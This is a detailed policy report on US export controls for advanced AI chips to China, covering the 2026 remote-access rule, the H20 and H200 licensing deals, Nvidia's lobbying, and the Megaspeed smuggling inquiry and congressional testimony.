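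Renting 700 chips at each of several sites will not always keep a customer below the threshold either. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as a single system. A customer might still rent from two unrelated providers, each below the threshold and unaware of the other. Splitting a training run between them would be awkward, since the chips have to exchange results constantly, but separate experiments or inference would be easy to divide.

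The rule also covers changes in how chips are used after export. If a Malaysian provider bought its chips when it had no Chinese customers and later rents 1,000 H100s to one, the provider needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export. The rule thus covers foreign cloud companies, which the 2024 proposal mostly did not. It doesn't appear to cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States, because those chips never leave the country. The House bill would still matter for those rentals.

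In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the government made several choices that help cloud companies:

| Provision | Who benefits |
|---|---|
| BIS judges license applications case by case | Providers with large Chinese customers |
| Existing providers have 90 days to get a license | The same providers, for a while |
| Commercial recommender systems are exempt | Providers that serve Chinese online stores and social media companies |
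| Chips for US-based companies are exempt from a new license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | American cloud companies with data centers there |

The last exemption matters most to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Under the diffusion rule, Oracle would have had to fit its Malaysian project under a percentage limit or get special status. Now it can bring in any number of chips without that license as long as someone reports the shipments, monthly according to Stan. A Malaysian rival has to apply for the license. But the exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so the rule on Chinese customers would still apply if Oracle wanted to rent more than 757 of its H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese company.

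The result is close to what Microsoft asked Trump for in February 2025, which was to abolish the national caps but keep conditions on how customers used the chips. Oracle also got much of what it wanted in the rule's content. However, it had called for any replacement to come out first as a proposal, and BIS instead released a 132-page interim final rule that took effect three days later.

Companies have until January 19, 2027 to comment. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as subjects to comment on. The law firm also thinks some of the government's statements about past rentals could be challenged, which matters to any provider that relied on the earlier advisory opinions.

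Comments are unlikely to help existing providers because of the schedule. These providers must have received a license by February 17, when their 90 days end, less than a month after the comment period closes. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025. At that pace, they would have to apply by about December 17.

The rule's timing may reflect pressure on the Commerce Department. Shortly before the rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that it could help the department answer its critics. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported that officials were also under pressure over Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company suspected of renting American chips to Chinese firms. Although BIS did not write the rule, the text lists a BIS division director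 as the contact for technical questions, such as how companies should count their chips.

### Nvidia's own limit

Days before the rule, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies that at least 51% of their revenue had to come from outside China. The providers were unhappy, and one complaint was that "it will definitely hurt business" (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

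Nvidia's test was much looser than the government's for a large provider. A provider with 20,000 H100s that earned the same from each could rent 9,800 of them to Chinese companies, nearly 13 times the threshold in the November rule, and still get 51% of its revenue elsewhere. A provider with 500 H100s, all rented to one Chinese company, would fail Nvidia's test but stay below the government's threshold.

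A revenue test is somewhat useful because it identifies companies that exist mainly to serve China, and Nvidia can apply it by checking a customer's accounts instead of tracking each rental. The test might also have helped Nvidia argue that it was taking precautions, since a supplier's liability depends on what it knew.

The episode shows how the interests of chipmakers and cloud providers differ. Nvidia is paid when it sells the chip, regardless of who rents it afterwards, and can often sell to another buyer if a provider drops out. The provider has to keep the chip rented throughout its life, so it loses money if Nvidia or BIS rules out its intended customer.

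American cloud companies compete with the foreign providers that Nvidia was pressuring and that now need licenses in five countries. Nvidia prefers many customers to a few very large ones, so the exemption that helps Microsoft in Malaysia is less attractive to Nvidia if it leads local companies to buy fewer chips.

### Checking a provider's report

BIS could confirm some of what a cloud provider tells it, but the other sources get worse as the questions get more important:

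| Question | Where else BIS could look | What still depends on the provider |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips are at the site? | Sales records from Nvidia and server makers, inspections, electricity use | Very little |
| Who is the customer? | Company registers, bank records, intelligence | The real owner behind a reseller, if the provider knows it |
| How much computing did the customer use? | Invoices matched to payments, the customer's own publications | Detailed usage logs |
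| What was the computing for? | Occasionally a published model or paper | Nearly everything |

Inspections and electricity bills don't show who is renting the chips in a data center. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so a customer renting 758 of them would use about half a megawatt before cooling. That is about 1% of the power drawn by the chips in a data center with 65,000 H100s. The meter readings would be the same whether the customer was Chinese or Malaysian, and an export control officer walking through the building couldn't tell either.

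The rule requires data centers and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership, a kind of identity check that banks already do, and BIS can compare the answers with intelligence. But a supplier is responsible only for what it knows, which in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and it is hard to prove what an exporter knew about a reseller's customers. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in 2025 that the knowledge standard limits companies' liability for how others use their exports.

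The exemption for recommender systems will probably be the hardest part to enforce. These systems choose which products or videos to show someone, and they can run on the same GPUs as a language model. Alibaba runs online stores and also develops language models. If it rents 5,000 chips and says they are for recommendations, the provider may have no other evidence of how they are used, and BIS may have to rely entirely on what the provider reports.

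BIS could reduce this dependence by making audits a condition of each license. An outside auditor could compare a sample of usage logs with invoices and bank payments, and ask the customer to show what a few large jobs did. False statements void a license, so lying would be a serious risk for a provider. Under the rule, existing providers that continue without a license may also face "future export restrictions", and a cloud company that can't get Nvidia's next chip will soon have trouble competing. Audits would do much less about customers below the threshold, since their providers don't have to apply for a license.

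## Direct lobbying over sales to China

Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad partly because they have had so much trouble buying them. In the second half of 2025, the US government began to loosen its limits on sales to China. It let H20 sales resume about four months after restricting them, and in December it agreed to allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's computing performance. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the case for the H200 directly to President Trump, and the only number the two are known to have negotiated was the government's share of the money from sales. BIS did not reach either decision by revising a formula.

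### The return of the H20

In August 2025, BIS approved the H20, the same chip that officials had restricted in April because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It approved AMD's MI308 at the same time. No published technical assessment explains the change. The approvals came with a new condition that the government would receive 15% of the proceeds.

Officials made other trades involving export controls that summer. In July, BIS dropped a license requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service. BIS also reportedly held back other controls on China during tariff talks. Former officials objected, saying the United States had previously refused to bargain with China over export controls.

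Chinese companies had ordered about $16 billion of H20s in early 2025, and 15% of that would have been $2.4 billion, roughly ten times BIS's annual budget. A government that earns money from each license has a reason to grant it that is unrelated to security. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said export controls "aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either" (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

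The arrangement also had a legal problem. The Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and the export control statute bars BIS from charging fees for considering or issuing a license. The Congressional Research Service thought either ban could apply, depending on how the government collected the money.

Nvidia seems to have relied on this weakness. According to news reports, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to the 15%, the best-known condition on the H20 licenses. But Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House investigators in December 2026 that the company had declined to pay without a legal requirement, and had paid nothing on the small number of H20s it shipped. This account comes from *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026), a newsletter article that cites the transcript page by page.

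### Huang, Trump and the H200

Huang and Teter met Trump at the White House on December 3, 2025. Teter described Huang as Nvidia's "ultimate policymaker" and said Huang had decided that month to seek licenses for the H200 because he believed the older chip could help Nvidia compete with Huawei in China. Five days after the meeting, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200.

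Huang described the bargaining a year later, in an interview under oath whose transcript appears with the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Trump first asked for 50% of the H200 proceeds. Huang suggested 15%, and accepted when Trump decided on 25%. The drop from 50% to 25% saved Nvidia $2.5 billion on every $10 billion of sales. Huang told the lawmakers that he would have liked a lower share, but that the chance to compete in China was "a big gift for us".

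David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had also repeatedly raised the idea of selling more American chips to China to strengthen US technological leadership. Trump had said he was open to selling a weakened version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation, but important cabinet members opposed it, according to TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. The H200 is a Hopper chip, one generation older, so Huang got less than Trump had seemed willing to consider, though still much more than the published rules allowed.

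On January 14, 2026, Trump gave the government a better legal basis for its 25% by imposing an import tariff at that rate on certain advanced chips, including the H200. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so the government can charge the tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China, without calling it a tax on exports.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang's testimony showed how far the administration had "put U.S. national security up for sale". All four lawmakers present were dissatisfied because Huang repeatedly said he couldn't recall important details, including some of his communications with the administration. White House lawyers had emailed his team beforehand to urge "thoughtful consideration" of what he disclosed. Huang's lawyer said they had given no instruction to withhold information.

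Most of what the public knows about these talks comes from the memories of two Nvidia executives, who both say they have forgotten a good deal. A written comment or committee minutes would have recorded what Nvidia said about the chip.

### Limits that fit two chips

On January 15, 2026, BIS carried out Trump's decision with a rule that moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

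The H200 uses the same processor as the H100, so its TPP is also 15,832. Its advantage is faster memory, at 4,800 GB/s. AMD lists its competing chip, the MI325X, at 2,614.9 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 2,614.9 × 8 = 20,919. Its memory runs at 6,000 GB/s.

| Chip | TPP | Share of the 21,000 limit | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Share of the 6,500 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
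| H20 | 2,368 | 11% | 4,000 | 62% |
| H200 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 99.6% | 6,000 | 92% |
| GB200, per processor | About 40,000 | 190% | About 8,000 | 123% |

The MI325X falls 81 points below the first limit. BIS almost certainly chose 21,000 with that chip in mind, since 21,000 is the first round thousand above the chip's score. If officials had wanted to allow only the H200, limits of 16,000 and 5,000 would have been enough. Commerce had rejected AMD's weaker chip for China in 2024, but this time AMD gained more from the limits than Nvidia did.

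BIS had also fitted its limits to a product in 2022, but it did so to restrict that product. The January rule is more like the computer limit of August 2000, which the White House set just above a machine that manufacturers were planning. An innocent explanation is that Trump had already announced that China could buy the H200, and BIS then had to write a rule that permitted it. The calculation shows that officials chose the products before the numbers, but not whether anyone at BIS thought the choice of products was a good one.

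The limits also allow another round of redesigns. Nvidia could offer a Blackwell chip with about half its normal computing performance and a fifth less memory bandwidth that would still beat the H200 by about a third on both measures. BIS could refuse the license under case-by-case review, but it would no longer start from a presumption of denial.

Exporters also may not sell more than half as many units of a chip to China as they sell to American customers. By May 2026 BIS had approved nearly 580,000 H200s for China, so Nvidia would need to sell about 1.16 million in the United States to ship them all. The limit is probably harder for AMD to meet, because it has a much smaller share of the American market.

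### Nvidia's part in the license terms

The January rule left many details to the individual licenses, and Nvidia helped write those details. Teter testified that a senior Commerce official asked him to help work out the terms on which Chinese companies could buy the chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, wanted a single set of terms. Teter sent a draft to prospective buyers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, worked their edits into a proposal for the US government, and joined a call with US agencies about which conditions the buyers would accept.

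Some of this is ordinary, since BIS negotiates conditions with applicants, and a condition that every buyer rejects only delays a refusal of the license. Nvidia was well placed to know what conditions its customers would accept, but BIS had few ways to check its claims. If Nvidia reported that ByteDance would never accept a certain audit, officials could not easily tell whether ByteDance meant it or was bargaining, and Nvidia profited if they believed the refusal was final.

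The disputed condition concerned the buyers' own customers. Officials wanted Alibaba, which rents out computing power, to find out who was using the chips. Representative Ro Khanna asked Teter about a reported Nvidia proposal to apply some of these checks only to purchases of $1 billion or more. A purchase that large would include tens of thousands of H200s, so the proposal could have exempted many users from those checks. Teter could not recall the final figure, but said that more detailed checks on smaller users might lead cloud companies to reject the terms. He also could not recall whether the licenses required follow-up inspections, and said he had not started any.

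BIS needed to know what Chinese companies would agree to, and it relied on the company that wanted to sell to them for that information. Having more chip engineers would not have removed this dependence.

### Reports of pressure on licensing staff

In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed BIS staff in recent months to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter. Two of them said he had in some cases told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

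An approval over other departments' objections is not necessarily irregular, since those departments can appeal. It would matter a great deal whether they had the chance to appeal and took it. The speed is more striking because chip companies had complained the year before about the agency's slow licensing.

Kessler had publicly defended the policy when the rule came out in January, saying, "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security." On the most favorable reading, he was carrying out a decision the president had already made and pressing staff to move ahead with it even though they had not accepted it.

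The day after that report, EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) described BIS license records that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had released. They include these approvals:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| ByteDance, including a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
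| Tencent, including a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | None listed |

The repeated figure of 75,000 looks like a limit for each buyer. DiDi, a ride-hailing company, got as many chips as Alibaba, and it is very unlikely that the two wanted the same number. The limit seems to have applied to each chipmaker separately, since ByteDance and Tencent could each get 150,000 chips by ordering from both.

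Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved about a quarter of them, which is some evidence that it was not approving applications automatically. However, the records end on May 11, before the "recent months" in The Information's report. They also show that BIS knowingly approved sales to Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump had approved new curbs on Nvidia's sales to China three times but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stalled them. The November rule on renting, written by the National Security Council and the Treasury, came out about a week later. If the report is accurate, it may explain why the White House did not leave the drafting to BIS. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to calls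 for tighter chip curbs by saying, "We just need them enforced" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bessent on AI chip curbs*).

Kessler's reported haste fits the policy Trump announced in December 2025, but Lutnick's reported delay goes against the president's wishes. Lutnick may have had his own view of the national interest, or may have been protecting a wider trade negotiation. The delay would also be consistent with Nvidia having more influence over Commerce than over the White House. The anonymous accounts aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

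### What the companies spent

Nvidia spent little on lobbying when the controls began. Its spending jumped in early 2025, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. The lobbying tracker Legis1 has a figure for the first half of that year.

| Period | Nvidia's federal lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $90,000 | Goldman |
| 2023 | $500,000 | Goldman |
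| First quarter of 2024 | $160,000, to two outside firms | Wccftech |
| First quarter of 2025 | Close to $1 million | Wccftech |
| First half of 2025 | More than $1.7 million | Legis1 |

Legis1 puts Nvidia's earlier spending at $350,000 a year, which doesn't match the 2023 figure. Lobbying totals often differ depending on whether they include payments to outside firms. By any of these counts, it was spending several times as much by 2025. Nvidia hired the lobbying firm BGR and built an in-house team of five, some of whom had lobbied for Intel or the Semiconductor Industry Association.

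The cloud companies started with much larger lobbying budgets. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each spent roughly $10 million or more in 2023, though that covered many issues, including taxes and privacy law. In January 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* reported record spending across the industry.

These totals are a poor measure of lobbying about China because a company reports one amount per quarter and lists the issues it lobbied on, without dividing the money among them. Nvidia's issues include quantum computing, energy and workforce policy, and Congress.wiki ranks them by splitting the amount in each filing evenly among its issues.

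On December 1, 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported that Teter had helped direct a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he was a longtime board member. The effort was meant to persuade lawmakers to let the industry keep selling technology to China. Sources told CBS News that Teter spoke with government officials, including Lutnick, several times a day.

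Teter testified the next day that Commerce had asked for his help with the license terms, and that he had spoken with Trump only once as general counsel. His account and the earlier one may both be true, since officials who rely on a company's lawyer to draft their conditions will talk to him often.

When the association wrote to BIS in 2023, it spoke for nearly the whole American chip industry and asked mostly for clearer definitions. Equipment makers sell different products to different Chinese customers, so they had at least some reason to want a different strategy from Nvidia's. Nvidia's general counsel was helping to direct the association, so an official who heard the same message from both Nvidia and the association could have mistaken it for two independent opinions.

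Lobbying reports leave out some of the money Nvidia has committed in Washington. The company pledged $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project, according to *What Trump Did After the Nvidia Warnings* (Barber, 2026), a newsletter citing The New York Times. That is nearly 15 times what Nvidia reported for lobbying in the first half of 2025, though the pledge does not prove that the company got anything in return.

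### The GAIN AI Act

In Congress, the chipmakers came into conflict with their own biggest customers over the GAIN AI Act of 2025, which would have made Nvidia and AMD offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control*, a company seeking an export license would have had to confirm that US customers didn't want the chips, that no US orders were waiting, and that the sale would not delay domestic deliveries or harm American companies operating abroad.

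Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill. They buy many chips and compete with Alibaba for cloud customers, so getting chips first would have helped them both as buyers and as competitors. Nvidia said it would never deprive American customers of chips, and argued that the bill would restrict competition worldwide to solve a problem that did not exist. Tom's Hardware thought Nvidia's argument was technically true, since Chinese buyers could get only cut-down Hopper chips. The argument became less convincing a few days later, when Trump allowed China to buy the full H200, which American companies also use.

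The White House also lobbied against the bill, and lawmakers left it out of the annual defense bill in December 2025. Huang met with Trump and members of Congress in Washington that week. His visit doesn't fully explain the omission. The provision was already in trouble because Trump's own party would have had to pass it over his objections.

The cloud companies got part of what they wanted. Six weeks later, BIS's January rule included the certificate that sales to China would not delay American orders, which is close to the bill's third condition, but it left out the right of first refusal. BIS can barely check the certificate and can rewrite the rule, so the certificate is worth much less to Microsoft than a place in the queue guaranteed by law. Even so, the rule looks like a compromise between Nvidia and its customers.

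### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Supporters of tighter controls tried again in 2026 with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would write limits on the most advanced chips into law and give Congress more oversight of the Commerce Department's licensing. In July the act became part of the Senate's version of the defense bill for fiscal 2027. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by late September the two companies were asking the White House and senior Commerce officials to get it removed or softened. The companies argued that broad restrictions would speed up China's own chip development and cost American firms a large market.

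Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had attended a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before. Before the visit, Senator Warren had written to Trump asking him to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations.

A scandal then weakened Nvidia's position. Huang resigned in November after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia later reinstated him. Beijing denies that she was a spy. On November 12, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress increasingly agreed on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Lawmakers were pushing at least four chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track advanced processors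 to prevent smuggling.

None of this was law by early December. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In remarks his office released on December 6, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican sponsor of the AI OVERWATCH Act, was still urging the Senate to pass it (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026). Lawmakers had dropped the GAIN AI Act from the previous year's defense bill just before releasing the text, so a provision in one chamber's version may not reach the final bill.

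Banks said that over 60% of Americans opposed sending China the best chips. In the survey he cited, 57% favored strict limits on such sales and 36% opposed them. His higher figure seems to come from a broader question, in which 64% said trade policy should prioritize preventing a Chinese military advantage. Most respondents were on his side either way, but polls rarely decide companies' fights over license conditions.

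### Did the sales keep China on American technology?

Nvidia's main argument for selling to China is that it keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. They write their AI software for Nvidia's chips, and moving it to Huawei's chips takes time and money. If Washington cuts off the supply, they have to switch, and Huawei gets their money and their help finding and fixing faults in its own software.

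Critics reply that China had decided to replace American chips long before the controls. In 2014, its government issued a national plan for a self-sufficient chip industry. In their view, American sales supply Chinese AI companies with computing power until Huawei can make enough chips of its own, and don't delay the replacement.

Nvidia, unlike its opponents, expected its chips to regain or at least hold ground in China once sales resumed. But it shipped only a small number of H20s after August 2025, because China's government raised security concerns about the chip and then blocked it. Beijing also held back approvals for the H200, and shipments piled up in Hong Kong. In November 2026, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped selling licensed Hopper chips to China. The investment firm Bernstein projected that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market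 would fall from about 40% in 2025 to 8% by the end of 2026, with Huawei reaching about 50%.

Nvidia can answer that the controls had already driven Chinese customers away. Within about five months in 2025, Washington allowed sales of the H20, restricted them and allowed them again for a fee, so Chinese buyers might well have concluded that American supply was unreliable. That argument is reasonable, and the market figures can't separate the effect of US restrictions from that of Chinese policy. But it is an argument against having imposed the controls, and gives much less reason to think that licenses granted in 2026 would win the customers back.

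Applications for 3.4 million of the chips suggest that customer demand remained strong. In September 2026, China's industry ministry reportedly asked ByteDance and Alibaba how many units of another Nvidia product, a workstation chip, they planned to buy. Beijing seems to be rationing American chips to protect Huawei's sales while monitoring what its AI companies need. Nvidia's argument assumed that Chinese companies would be free to choose which chips to buy.

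The critics' fears have not come true through licensed sales either, again mostly because Beijing kept the chips out of Chinese data centers. The 580,000 approved H200s would have had about three times the computing performance of the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies ordered in early 2025. House records list the H200s as approved but not shipped, and Teter said that only a relatively small number ever shipped.

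While the licenses stood, China's government could have let the chips in only when Huawei fell short. It may also have learned that refusing chips can lead Washington to offer better ones. The Congressional Research Service warned in September 2025 that China might use its complaints about the H20 to press for better chips, and three months later Washington offered it the H200.

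## What the agency learned from Nvidia about smuggled chips

BIS can count the chips it licenses for China from exporters' applications, but it has to learn about smuggled chips from tips, intelligence, inspections or the companies that sold them. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting the company's AI chips. In December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling them.

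### What an investigator needs to know

An investigator who suspects diversion has to find out who bought a chip, where it is now, and who has owned it in between. Nvidia knows the first buyer, but that is often a company that builds the chips into servers and sells them on. The server maker has the next buyer's name on its invoice, and a distributor may know the one after that. BIS has to identify each of these companies before it can ask for their records.

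Serial numbers connect these records, so an inspector who finds a chip in the wrong country can trace its first sale. If a customer bought 1,000 servers and an officer counts 1,000 in a Malaysian data center, the officer still needs the seller's list of serial numbers to tell whether they are the same servers.

Resales are harder to track, since the owner of a used server may not tell Nvidia who bought it. But Nvidia still provides repairs and technical support for its chips, and a warranty claim from an unexpected country would be a good clue to smuggling. BIS would learn of the claim only if Nvidia passed it on or investigators asked for it.

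A seller has reasons both to look for such clues and to avoid them. Its liability depends partly on what it knew, so a company that investigates a customer closely may learn something that makes its next sale illegal. Ignoring the facts on purpose is no defense, but deliberate avoidance is hard to prove.

### "No evidence" of diversion

In May 2025, Huang told reporters in Taiwan, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," and pointed out that Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tons. That weight would do little to stop an owner willing to pay for freight. Most of the restricted chips then in use were also older models in much smaller servers.

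Prosecutors have since brought cases that are hard to reconcile with his statement. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants charged in six investigations under the Trump administration over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. Some defendants have admitted guilt. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s.

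If "billions" means at least $2 billion, and each chip cost $40,000 including its share of the server, the six investigations involved about 50,000 chips. Outside estimates are higher. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) is a report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its median estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they could have filled about 68 clusters like the one DeepSeek used to train V3.

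The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand, because outsiders had to piece it together from news reports, sellers' offers and other indirect evidence. Even 10,000 would contradict the idea that diversion wasn't happening. But a figure that could be wrong by a factor of ten does little to help BIS decide how many inspectors to send, or where. Records from Nvidia and the server makers would narrow the range, at least for the first few sales of each chip.

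Huang's claim about the evidence could have been sincere even if diversion was common, because a company that doesn't look hard for diversion will not find much. By March 2026, diversion worried both parties enough that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote a joint letter about it.

BIS did not rely on Nvidia's word. Its investigators had been looking into one of Nvidia's customers for months when Huang spoke, and they asked Nvidia for its sales records that same month.

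### The Megaspeed inquiry

The customer was Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of helping move Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it conducted "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

The fullest official account is the joint statement the two departments released on November 17, 2026. According to the statement, Commerce noticed suspicious activity through its own monitoring and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal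 investigation.

If this account is accurate, BIS found the lead without Nvidia's help but needed the company to trace the sales. At least four months passed between the start of the inquiry and the request for records, and the departments did not explain the gap. Investigators may have wanted to avoid alerting anyone too early, or BIS may have been short of staff.

Nvidia may have stopped selling to Megaspeed because it found a problem with the company in its own records, or because its lawyers decided that it should not supply anyone under investigation. Only the first reason would mean that Nvidia had evidence of diversion a month after Huang said there was none.

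News reports differ on what happened to the Commerce inquiry. Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the department stopped its inquiry after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported that Commerce paused the inquiry at the Justice Department's request.

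Both reports could be accurate. Agencies often suspend a civil inquiry while prosecutors build a criminal case, and a company that receives a request for records normally has a lawyer call the agency. The allegation is serious because it suggests that when the company objected, officials gave up evidence they needed. Other insiders had told CBS News that smuggling cases were dying inside Commerce. But the public record doesn't show what Nvidia's lawyer asked for, or whether the call affected the decision.

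The joint statement does not settle the question. The departments said they wanted to correct "inaccurate information" in news reports, but did not identify it or mention the lawyer. They also praised Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose conduct was part of the controversy. The dates are probably reliable, since investigators' files would contradict a false one. But the statement is weak evidence that the inquiry went well, because a department under suspicion was judging its own work.

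On November 23, 2026, BIS filed a rule putting Megaspeed and related companies on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) counted seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The companies now need a license for every item the regulations cover, and BIS will deny applications by default. A committee representing the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy made the decision. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not say that they had diverted anything.

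The listing came 17 months after the site visit. For more than a year of that time, the government left the most visible restriction on Megaspeed to Nvidia, whose voluntary "no sell" list was one of the few public signs of caution about Megaspeed. Another supplier would have had to decide for itself whether to sell to Megaspeed. The delay isn't proof of neglect, because secrecy can help a criminal investigation.

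No charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed were public by early December 2026. The Justice Department has said it will act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

### What Huang told Congress

The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang's Declination to Testify* (2026) records that Huang declined Warren's invitation to testify about export controls in June 2026.

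Nvidia announced Jensen Huang's resignation in the middle of that month. The board reinstated him on November 23, and President Trump took some of the credit (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Trump said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). He also said Nvidia should continue investigating its own compliance with export controls.

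The Justice Department was still investigating Megaspeed when the president vouched for Jensen Huang, the head of Megaspeed's chip supplier, Nvidia. The president may have been right about Huang, but prosecutors and BIS agents work for the president and could have taken his remarks as a hint about what he wanted them to find. An internal investigation by Nvidia would be useful to them only if they could check its findings against the underlying records.

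House investigators questioned Huang behind closed doors on December 1, and he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, compared his two opening statements:

| Subject | House, December 1 | Senate, December 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | It did not divert chips to China, "to the best of my knowledge" | He did not believe it was diverting chips |
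| Nvidia's past compliance | He believed Nvidia had complied with all applicable laws | Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully |
| Limits of company checks | No comparable admission | No company can stop smuggling alone |

The first Megaspeed statement was about what the company had done, but the second was about what Huang had believed, so it could remain true even if prosecutors proved diversion. Huang also told the Senate that he had seen the recent reports and that Nvidia had teams looking into them.

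Under questioning, Huang went further than either written statement, saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He still maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, said Huang had also admitted to House investigators that some chips had reached China.

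Huang's view has changed a lot since May 2025, but the public can't yet tell when or why. By December 2026, the cases against 17 smuggling defendants were public. Evidence of what Nvidia's staff knew in 2024 and 2025, and what they told BIS, would matter more. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness". He also said that Huang's account did not match that of Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, and that he believed Teter more.

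The government also knew things that Nvidia did not. Jensen Huang said he never received a defensive briefing, in which intelligence officials warn someone that a foreign government may be targeting them. If officials suspected Alice Huang while her company was buying Nvidia's chips, a warning might have prevented some sales, but it might also have alerted her. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reported that a Republican senator was demanding letters from Commerce that would show what it had told Nvidia. Those letters would be better evidence than either side's recollections.

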